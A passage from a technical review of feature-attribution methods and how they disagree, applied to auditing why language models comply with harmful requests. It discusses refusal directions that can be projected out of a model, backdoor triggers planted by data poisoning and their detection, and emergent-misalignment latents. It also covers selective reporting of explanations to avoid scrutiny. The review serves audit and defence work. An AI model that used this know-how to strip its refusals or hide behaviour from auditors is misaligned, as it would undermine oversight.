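- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

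The other two measures, Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, cover any set of features the analyst chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

Suppose that four words have gradient norms of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and signed products of −6, 2, 3 and 1. With $k=3$, the measures give:

| Measure | Ranking products by size | Ranking products by signed value |
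|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1.00 | – |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | – |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | – |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.00 | – |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.83 | 0.33 |

An analyst could report near-perfect agreement or none at all from the same eight numbers. Krishna and colleagues define the last two measures without specifying whether to rank by size or by signed value. Sign agreement also means little when one attribution is a norm, because every norm counts as positive and the measure then only counts the shared words that have a positive product.

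### What the experiments found

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to four datasets. Two of the datasets are tables. COMPAS has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two contain AG-News articles and ImageNet photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to an LSTM for the news and a convolutional network for the photographs.

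Four of the methods use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, only query the model. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates the average effect of adding each feature, across all possible orders of adding the features.

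For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On the news articles, with $k=11$, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, which Krishna and colleagues describe as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features. That description is too strong, because rank agreement counts a feature only if both methods put it in the same position. Suppose two methods picked the same eleven words in the same order, except that one method's top word came last in the other. No word would have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement would be 0.

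Chance also affects the measures differently. Two random orders of COMPAS's seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so high feature agreement there is unsurprising. For the news articles, the top eleven words are a quarter of the average text, so random orders would share about 25% of them, but the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61%.

For choosing a reduction, the most useful result in the tables is that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, across all the measures and models. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. Only the second pair multiplies by the input.

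Logistic regression shows why this split needn't involve any error. As with the linear models that Han and colleagues discuss, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return a multiple of the weights, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both return a multiple of the weights times the input. Methods within each group must therefore agree, but the two groups can rank the features differently, even though the model is fully transparent.

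Agreement between methods also varied with the unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 participants, half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in an audit because an unexpected explanation may be the one that reveals a fault.

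Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no way to settle them. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

### Disagreement in transformers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (*A Song of (Dis)agreement*, 2022) compared attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on an LSTM that reads text in both directions. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples per run. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders.

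Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, they used DeepLIFT, which traces how each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a baseline input. Grad-SHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, estimate the same kind of average as KernelSHAP.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST2 | LSTM, SST2 | DistilBERT, MultiNLI | LSTM, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
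| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A $\tau$ of 0.05 means that two rankings order 52.5% of the pairs the same way, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. On DistilBERT, only methods with closely related implementations agreed even moderately.

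The first row suggests that numerical error explains part of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP averages the same gradients as Integrated Gradients, but at random points between baseline and input. If both methods use the same padding-token baseline, as Neely and colleagues describe, they estimate the same integral, so their rankings should match apart from sampling error and any noise the software adds. The rankings almost matched on the LSTM, but $\tau$ was only about 0.5 on DistilBERT. We should not expect two methods with different definitions to agree more closely than that, but sampling error alone would not lower their $\tau$ to 0.05.

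Full rankings also give much weight to words that hardly matter. For the review sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their correlation with other methods, because nobody has shown that one ideal ranking exists. They recommend trying several methods and having people check the results against their intuition about the task. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

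Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that attribution methods systematically select different classes of words, and that the methods which agree most with the others, and with people, have similar preferences. Much of the disagreement disappeared when they compared syntactic spans, such as noun phrases, instead of single tokens. For example, a method that picks "insurance" and one that picks "commercial" may be selecting different tokens from the same phrase. Letting the number of important spans vary between texts, instead of fixing $k$, raised agreement further.

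An auditor who plans to remove a whole phrase can ignore disagreement between methods within it. But methods are more likely to agree by chance when the units are larger, and they always agree if the whole text is one span. A span-level comparison therefore needs a random baseline with spans of the same size.

### From disagreement to error

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) object to treating disagreement between attributions as a sign of failure. Their example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ with a baseline of (1, 0), because then only $x_2$ changes along the path. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. They conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods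 share their baseline, path, way of perturbing the input and definition of a missing feature; otherwise, it reflects the differences in these choices.

This is slightly overstated. In a model that adds separate functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, changing the baseline for $x_1$ cannot change the score of $x_2$. Here it changes that score from ½ to 1, which proves that the two features interact. Disagreement between methods with different designs can be informative if the analyst knows what each design would give for a simpler model.

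For practical use, Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same score and use the same units, such as tokens or words.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Measure each method's numerical error against a run with more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The first step alone would catch many cases, since Nguyen's rankings for a logit and a log-probability correlated at only 0.57. The third step would have been useful for DistilBERT.

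Two reductions of the same gradient pass all of these checks, because they share an output score and tokens and neither involves sampling. Under the protocol, a gradient norm and a signed product would therefore count as substantively disagreeing, although they measure different things by design. The checklist does include whether scores are signed, absolute, normalised or aggregated, but only under how features are defined and displayed. The reduction should be among the choices that must match before a disagreement counts as substantive.

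When the norm and the product disagree within one map, both numbers are useful, and the analyst does not have to decide which is wrong. If a token has a large norm and a strongly negative product, the output is sensitive to that token, and the token lowers the output to first order. If the norm is large but the product is near zero, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the embedding.

Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods, including gradients, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, that all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records temperature plus electrical noise, and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. These methods all credit the second reading, even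 though it carries no information about temperature on its own. The credit correctly shows that the model relied on that reading, but it would be wrong to conclude that the reading is related to temperature.

### The impossibility theorem and what it covers

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline) and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds when the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

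A one-feature example shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare the model $f(x)=x$ with a model $g$ that rises at a rate of 2 until $x=0.75$ and then falls at a rate of 2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature scores 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Anyone who judges from the score alone whether the output is rising must treat both models the same way. If they say "rising" with probability $q$, they are right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $g$ with probability $1-q$, the same as if they had guessed at random with those odds without seeing the score.

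With several features, completeness fixes only the total of their scores. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, linearity makes each feature's score depend only on its own function, so the argument works feature by feature. The model class must also be rich enough to contain models like $g$, which bend sharply near the input and keep their values elsewhere.

The theorem doesn't cover gradient norms, which are neither complete nor linear, or gradient times input, which is linear but complete only in special cases such as linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient succeeds at very local questions, and here its values for $f$ and $g$ are 1 and −2. But a reduction the theorem doesn't cover can still be inadequate. The gradient norms are 1 and 2, which don't show that $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling. Taking the norm of an Integrated Gradients vector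 also breaks both assumptions, and in this example it still gives 1 for both models, the same uninformative score as before.

Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so disagreement is unavoidable. This is looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove. Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties in the theorem, and the theorem would apply to it even if there were no other method to disagree with. The theorem also concerns what can happen for some model in a class, and a particular trained model may bend much less sharply than $g$.

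*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the result as purely negative and as unsurprising, since nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups instead. Calling the result purely negative is a little unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. In the example above, evaluating the model at 1 and again at 1.01 would answer the question.

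### Averaging, and training for consensus

Averaging attributions is a useful remedy for disagreement when they are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging $n$ estimates divides the typical error by $\sqrt n$. For instance, averaging many runs of Grad-SHAP would bring its ranking closer to the exact one.

When two attributions measure different quantities, there is no common value for the average to approach. Take four words with these scores:

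| Word | Gradient norm | Signed product | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | −2 | **4.00** | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | **2.0** |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| D | 1 | **6** | 3.50 | 2.5 |

The answer is A if the question is which word's embedding the output is most sensitive to, and D if the question is which word to delete to weaken the output, provided the products estimate deletion well. Averaging the ranks puts B first, which answers neither question. Averaging the scores puts A first, although deleting A would strengthen the output. The average score also depends on how the model stores its embeddings, because the norm does. If a change of scale halved every norm, D would come first with an average score of 3.25.

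*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a sounder case for averaging, with a computer-checked proof. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders, so any single ranking of the features must be wrong about some of the models. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP scores over many trained models. Because all these scores come from one method, the average has a clear meaning. It describes how much equally good models typically rely on each feature, but it doesn't describe the single model that produced a particular harmful answer.

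A developer could instead change the model, by adding a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between two attribution methods. This may make the model easier to explain, but disagreement can also fall because the model discards information. Suppose a linear model has weights of 1 and 0.9 and an input of (1, 2). The gradient ranks the first feature higher, but multiplying each weight by its input gives 1 and 1.8, which ranks the second higher. If training shrinks the second weight to 0.1, the products become 1 and 0.2, and the rankings agree only because the model now nearly ignores a feature it used before. Retraining also doesn't help an auditor explain an output that the old model has already produced.

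### Choosing the convenient explanation

Disagreement matters more when the person who supplies the explanation has something to gain from it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a provider who wants explanations that neither the person affected nor an examiner can contest. The paper argues that because there is no single correct explanation, the provider has enough freedom to find such an explanation, even without designing the model to deceive a particular method.

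Reductions make it easy to report attributions selectively. An analyst can explain a logit, a log-probability or a contrast, and reduce each gradient with an L1 norm, an L2 norm, a signed product or its absolute value. Three backward passes then give twelve attributions, and an outsider with access to the model could reproduce all of them. A developer accused of tying names to film ratings could publish the ranking with "eastwood" at the bottom and withhold the one with "eastwood" at the top. Sarpong and Commey's checklist would make the chosen attribution reproducible, but the developer could fill it in truthfully without mentioning the other eleven.

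The argument is strongest when the provider chooses the method after seeing the results and nobody else can run the model. An examiner who fixes the output score and the reduction in advance removes much of the provider's freedom to choose. An examiner who can query the model can also delete "eastwood" and see how the prediction changes. That change depends on how the examiner deletes the word, but not on the choice of norm.

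Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, warn that someone acting in bad faith could look for a method that supports their preferred claim about which data influenced a model. This is the same kind of selection, but among methods that score training documents instead of input tokens.

### Families of training-data methods

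Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 such methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients of the training loss, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. For each pair of methods, they measured how similarly the methods represent documents, how well their full rankings correlate, and how well one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

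Within families of methods, the representations were very similar, but the rankings correlated only moderately. Across families, agreement was low on all three measures, and this pattern was stable across models. Only pairs within a family consistently predicted each other's choices more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise choosing a substitute from the same family when a method takes too much compute. Neely and colleagues found similar results for related implementations. In both cases, the agreement may come from shared computation, so it isn't independent evidence that either method is right.

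One finding looks contradictory. Plain gradient methods and a version adjusted for the curvature of the loss predicted each other's choices well, although their rankings had a negligible correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree about pairs of documents even when their overall rankings differ. But a full ranking consists of nothing except such pairs. The explanation probably lies in the prediction test, which fits one weight for each output being explained and allows that weight to be negative. A method that ranks every document in exactly the reverse order would therefore score 100%. Without ties, the accuracy is about

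$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

so 75% corresponds to a $\tau$ of either 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero, the two rankings must run in the same direction in some cases and in opposite directions in others. An analyst who used one method in place of the other would then sometimes list the documents that most hindered an output as the ones that most encouraged it.

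## Which reduction suits an audit of a harmful output

An auditor who asks why a model produced a harmful output could be asking at least five different questions. Each needs its own output score, rule for reducing the map, and check. In the table, "log-odds" is the log-probability of complying minus the log-probability of refusing. The last column shows which choices are supported by experiments and which rest on argument alone.

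| Question | Output score | Input-side rule | Tokens eligible for credit | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What made the model comply rather than refuse? | log-odds | signed: erasure, or a signed product where erasure costs too much | prompt | delete tokens, measure the log-odds again | deletion tests on other contrasts; argument alone for refusals |
| Which tokens could change the outcome if edited? | log-odds | norm of the gradient | tokens someone could rewrite | rewrite them, see whether the outcome flips | tests on classification tasks, weak for instruction-tuned models |
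| Does the prompt contain an unknown trigger? | log-odds | norm to screen, then deletion | all text from outside the developer | delete the suspect, then insert it elsewhere | tests on small classifiers; argument alone for chat models |
| What moved an internal feature? | hidden state projected onto the feature's direction | signed contribution | tokens before the position measured | delete tokens, measure the projection again | one masking test for truthfulness; argument alone for refusal |
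| Which training tokens taught the behaviour? | log-probability of each training token | signed change caused by fine-tuning | responses in the training data | retrain without those tokens' loss | one retraining experiment; argument alone for preferring this score to others |

### What made the model comply rather than refuse

An audit of a harmful output needs a contrast between compliance and refusal. In the worked example, the logit of compliance alone gave the top rank to a token whose removal made compliance almost certain. Real models can refuse in many different words, so *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses two sets of eight tokens. One includes "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the other includes "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The paper combines the logits in each set with a log-sum-exp, and the difference between the two results is the log-odds of one set against the other.

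The paper also tests whether a part of the network affects refusal in particular or just has large effects on everything. It divides the part's effect on refusal by its median effect on 16 control vocabularies of the same size, eight of them random and eight matched to the original tokens by the length of their unembedding rows. A ratio near 1 means the part affects refusal about as much as it affects the controls. An auditor could run the same test on prompt tokens. If a token also ranks first for random word sets, its high score isn't evidence about refusal.

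A response's opening words are an imperfect sign of what follows. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores refusal in Llama 3.2 3B by the log-probability of "I can't". This phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses. But on a balanced sample the score's AUROC was 0.764, so a random refused prompt outscored a random answered one only 76% of the time. An attribution can therefore mislead an auditor about the refusal even if it explains such a score exactly.

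The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with instruction-tuned models built on the same base. They used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of "Okay" minus the logit of "Sorry" in the reasoning models, and the reverse difference in the instruction-tuned ones. They sorted prompt tokens into structural ones, such as "Write" and line breaks, and harmful ones, such as "bomb". The table gives averages over harmful requests from JailbreakBench, grouped by how the reasoning model's response ended. The ratio is the highest structural score divided by the highest harmful score.

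| Model | Ratio, eventual refusal | Ratio, harmful answer | Rank of first harmful token, eventual refusal | Rank of first harmful token, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 3.72 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models detect the harmful word early but that the instruction to produce a text outweighs it. The attribution does concentrate on structural tokens, but it is less clear that this explains harmful answers, because the reasoning models' ratio is almost the same for requests they went on to refuse (3.28) as for those they answered (3.50). The gap is slightly larger for the instruction-tuned models.

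The choice of contrast probably accounts for this. Most of the reasoning models' responses began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in refusal. In the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45. "Okay" minus "Sorry" therefore measures how the model starts its reasoning, which is the same whether it goes on to comply or refuse.

The conclusion about noticing harmful words also depends on whether the scores keep their sign. Suppose that "Write" adds 4 to the "Okay" side, "tutorial" adds 2, "a" adds 1 and "bomb" subtracts 3. "Bomb" then ranks last of the four by signed score but second by size. If we reverse the contrast, as Yang and colleagues did for the instruction-tuned models, "bomb" ranks first by signed score and stays second by size. Signed scores would therefore make two identical models, analyzed with opposite contrasts, appear to treat the harmful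 word in opposite ways. Unsigned scores make the comparison fair, but a high rank doesn't show whether the word pushed toward "Okay" or toward "Sorry". The appendix describing the analysis doesn't give the rule for reducing each token's vector. The published ranks fit unsigned scores somewhat better, since signed ones would tend to push harmful words down the reasoning models' lists.

To audit a reasoning model, an auditor has to contrast final answers and also decide how to treat the model's own reasoning. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats attributing the answer to sentences in that reasoning and attributing it to the prompt as separate tasks. An auditor who mixes the two risks the self-attribution fallacy, because the reasoning will usually predict the answer better than the prompt does.

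A refusal that the model wrote makes a better contrast than a stock phrase. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (OpenAI, 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample the same prompt repeatedly until they have both a bad and a good completion. They argue that attribution works best on text the model sampled. For a harmful answer, the auditor would use the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of a refusal sampled from the same prompt. If the model never refuses, the auditor has to write the refusal, and the attribution then depends partly on its wording.

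### Evidence for keeping the sign

GrAInS steers models, meaning it changes their behaviour by adding a vector to their internal states as they run. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) choose that vector using a contrastive attribution. (Lead author Duy Nguyen isn't the Nguyen who proposed the Attribution Contract.) Their output score is the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. They compute Integrated Gradients for each prompt token and sum the coordinates to get a signed score for that token.

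Their deletion test checks whether a score's sign matches the direction of a token's effect, which the comparisons of norms and products did not do. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B prefer the truthful answer more strongly. Removing the tokens with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. A norm, which has no sign, couldn't have separated the two groups. Tan and colleagues' masking test of signed scores also suggests that the sign is informative. Neither test involved refusals.

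To build the steering vector, Nguyen and colleagues mask the three most positive tokens, and separately the three most negative, in 50 examples. They record how the hidden state changes and extract the main direction of change. The table shows Llama's accuracy on three tests for different ways of choosing the tokens. Toxigen tests for toxic statements, and FaithEval tests whether the model sticks to a given text.

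| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 |
| Random choice | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | **71.1** |
| Integrated Gradients | **47.4** | **60.9** | 70.9 |

Random tokens give about a third of the improvement on the first two tests, so a working steering vector is only partial evidence that the attribution found the right tokens. Explaining the log-probability of a single response, instead of the difference between two, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 47.4% to 45.3% for Llama and from 59.9% to 57.0% for Qwen.

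Of these studies, Nguyen and colleagues come closest to comparing reductions, but they change the map along with the rule. They say that they sum coordinates for Integrated Gradients, but don't say how they reduce plain gradients. If they summed those too, they ranked tokens by the gradient's bare mean, which is uninformative. If they took a norm, no token could have had the negative score that the method needs. They didn't include gradient times input, the natural signed alternative. Integrated Gradients' lead of nearly six points over plain gradients on TruthfulQA therefore can't show that the integration mattered.

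Among signed rules, erasure is the best supported, since it usually beat the signed product in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests. It needs one forward pass per token, so a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 passes. If that is too many, an auditor could rank all the tokens by signed product and erase only the top fifty and bottom fifty. The bottom fifty matter because the signed product is an estimate and can get the sign wrong.

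### Which tokens could change the outcome if edited

A developer who wants to repair a system prompt needs to know which words to rewrite, and these may not be the words that pushed the model toward the harmful answer. The most useful word to rewrite might already oppose that answer but could oppose it more strongly, or it might have no effect yet. The norm of the contrastive gradient suits this purpose because it measures the largest effect of a small change in any direction.

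Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built an editor on this idea. It masks the tokens with the largest L1 gradient norms, and a second language model fills the gaps to fit a different label. The editor then searches for the smallest share of masked tokens that flips the prediction. With RoBERTa as the classifier, the edits flipped the prediction for every film review and changed an average of 17% of each review's words. In one review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" made the prediction negative although the rest of the text remained full of praise, which showed that the classifier relied on the number.

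Ross and colleagues also replaced gradient masking with random masking. The share of words that the edits changed then rose from 17% to 26% in film reviews and from 33% to 44% in reading-comprehension passages. However, they describe this as a change to the editor's training stage, so it is indirect evidence about which tokens to rewrite. They also use the gradient of a single label's logit, not a contrast. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editing test is more direct and does use a contrast, but the norm's advantage mostly disappeared on an instruction-tuned model.

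Two very different sets of tokens can each be enough to flip the outcome, so there may be no unique set to find. On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten, the human and automatic edits were about equally small (15% and 18% of the words), but the automatic edits changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a successful edit as proof that the other words didn't matter.

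A ranking of existing tokens cannot identify missing text. Ross and colleagues trained a classifier to favour whichever answer was near the phrase "It is interesting to note that". Their editor inserted part of that phrase in 17% of its edits, which revealed the fault. A gradient attribution could not have revealed it in a passage without the phrase. Similarly, if a model complied because its system prompt lacked a rule about medical dosages, every reduction would distribute credit among the words present. The check for this row should therefore allow insertions as well as replacements.

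### Whether an unknown trigger is present

Someone who tampers with training data can teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular word or phrase appears. An auditor looking for such a trigger doesn't know what it is or whether it exists. A norm suits the first pass because it can pick out a token regardless of the direction of its effect, and in Bastings and colleagues' experiments it found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT.

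*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a defence. It computes the gradient of the loss for the label that BERT predicts, takes the L2 norm for each token, and deletes the tokens with the largest norms. When the triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", 94% to 98% of the top-ranked tokens were triggers, depending on the dataset. When tokens were ranked by attention instead, only 36% to 61% were. When the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie", the figure for the gradient norm fell to between 60% and 76%.

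Finding the trigger turned out to be easier than removing it safely. These are the results for rare-word triggers on SST2:

| What the defence deletes | Triggered texts that still get the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 92.4% |
| Top three tokens, always | 36.7% | 75.8% |
| Top three tokens, only where the norm is below 1 | 60.4% | 91.4% |
| Exactly as many tokens as there are triggers | 12.2% | 92.4% |

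Deleting three tokens from every text ruins ordinary reviews. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, the word with the largest norm is "tedious", which the classifier should use. A large norm can't distinguish a trigger from a legitimately decisive word, and neither can deletion, because removing either one changes the output. But a trigger works everywhere, so an auditor can insert the suspect token into twenty unrelated prompts and check whether the behaviour appears. The defence didn't include this test, so it is supported only by argument.

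It may seem odd that the defence deletes tokens only when the norm is *small*. The reason is the choice of output score. With two labels, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ is

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla(z_A-z_B),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label $A$. A trigger makes the model extremely confident. At $p=0.999$ the norm is a hundredth of what it would be at $p=0.9$ for the same contrastive gradient. The factor $1-p$ leaves the ranking within a text unchanged, but it affects any threshold that an auditor applies across texts. Someone screening thousands of prompts by the size of the norm should use the log-odds, or the screen will mostly measure confidence.

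Some triggers don't consist of words. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the defence lowered the attacker's success rate on SST2 only from 95.5% to 94.1%. He et al. attribute this to the attack's clumsy paraphrases, which confused even untampered models. A simpler obstacle is that no single token carries the structure. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines attention with gradient size and adds noise to the suspected tokens instead of deleting them, but it also looks for the trigger in particular tokens.

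All these results concern classifiers. In a chat model, the trigger may affect a whole answer, the prompt may be a hundred times longer, and instruction tuning seems to make gradient norms a less reliable guide. Using the norm to choose candidates for deletion takes little compute, but failing to find a trigger this way would be poor evidence that none exists.

### What moved an internal feature

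Researchers often explain refusal with a direction inside the model instead of with output words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages the internal states at one layer over prompts that the model refuses, does the same for prompts that it answers, and subtracts:

$$r=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}} .$$

The projection $r\cdot h$ of a hidden state $h$ measures how strongly the state resembles a refusal. To find the prompt tokens responsible, the auditor replaces the output direction $v$ with $r$. With gradients, token $t$ gets the signed product $r^{\top}\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}x_t$. With contribution vectors, it gets $r\cdot c_t$, where the $c_t$ are now the parts of $h$. A signed rule fits because the auditor wants to know which tokens raised or lowered the projection. Hong and colleagues did this for truthfulness and checked it by masking, but none of the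 studies discussed here does the same for refusal.

The direction is itself a choice. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* averages either over the template tokens at the end of the prompt or over the whole chain of thought, and it repeats the calculation at many layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than a single direction, and computes a separate one for each of its evaluation sets. It tests a direction by adding it to the internal state or by projecting it out,

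$$x'=x-(x\cdot r)\,r ,$$

with $r$ scaled to length 1. The paper presents these interventions as tests of whether the direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that refusals normally pass through it. An auditor who finds no prompt token that lowered one refusal direction hasn't excluded the others.

Yang and colleagues tracked such a projection token by token. On harmful requests, the reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts had partly similar values while reading the prompt, but the reasoning models' values dropped at the first generated token. The gap between the paired models, relative to the average size of the projections, widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion and 100% for the 14-billion. Adding the refusal direction back at that position cut the rate of harmful answers on the StrongReject test from 37% to 7% in the 8-billion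 model and from 49% to 15% in the 7-billion.

These strong effects locate a position in the output, but they don't identify a cause in the prompt. The drop also isn't specific to harmful requests, because the 8-billion-parameter model showed it on harmless ones too. Forcing the response to begin with the word "Safety" worked about as well as the refusal direction, with rates of 4% and 20%. Yang and colleagues don't report injecting a random direction, so many other disturbances at this position might also reduce harmful answers.

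An auditor who doesn't know in advance which feature matters can get a list of candidates from a sparse autoencoder. As OpenAI explains in its work on emergent misalignment, sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activations into latents, which are features that people can often interpret. Each latent has its own direction. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models to become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice.

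Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank about two million latents by how much each contributed to a misaligned completion. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the completion's log-probability with respect to $a_t$. Their score is

$$\delta_{i,t}=(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

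This is a signed product restricted to one direction. It estimates how much resetting the latent to its average value would lower the log-probability. The method averages this estimate over the prompt tokens and subtracts the same quantity for a good completion of the same prompt. In a model that processes text from left to right, the prompt's activations don't depend on the completion, so the subtraction gives exactly the signed product for the difference in log-probability between the two completions.

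They applied it to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions, and to a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, its top 100 latents included more that could steer the model toward or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation. The same latent, associated with words like "outrage" and "screaming", ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

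Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient alone picks out latents that *could* cause a completion, while the product of the gradient and the activation picks out those that were also active. Suppose latent 1 has a gradient of 5 and sits at its average activation, and latent 2 has a gradient of 1 and is 3 above its average. The gradient ranks latent 1 first, but the product, with activation measured from the average, is 0 for latent 1 and 3 for latent 2. The product therefore ranks latent 2 first, which is the right order for explaining what happened.

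But their test doesn't check this advantage. Steering measures the effect of turning a latent up, which they say the gradient predicts better than the product does. Ranking by gradient size might have found even more latents that steer. They compared the product only with the difference in activation, which uses no gradient and needs a second model. They could have tested what the product estimates by setting the top latents to their average value and measuring the change in log-probability.

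Averaging over $t$ discards information that an auditor needs to identify which tokens mattered. For example, a latent with a score of +4 at one token and −4 at another averages to zero. Keeping a separate score for each token shows where in the prompt the latent mattered, although by a middle layer each position already contains information from earlier ones. The auditor can then attribute the latent's value at that position back to the input tokens, using $d_i$ in place of $r$.

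### Which training tokens taught the behaviour

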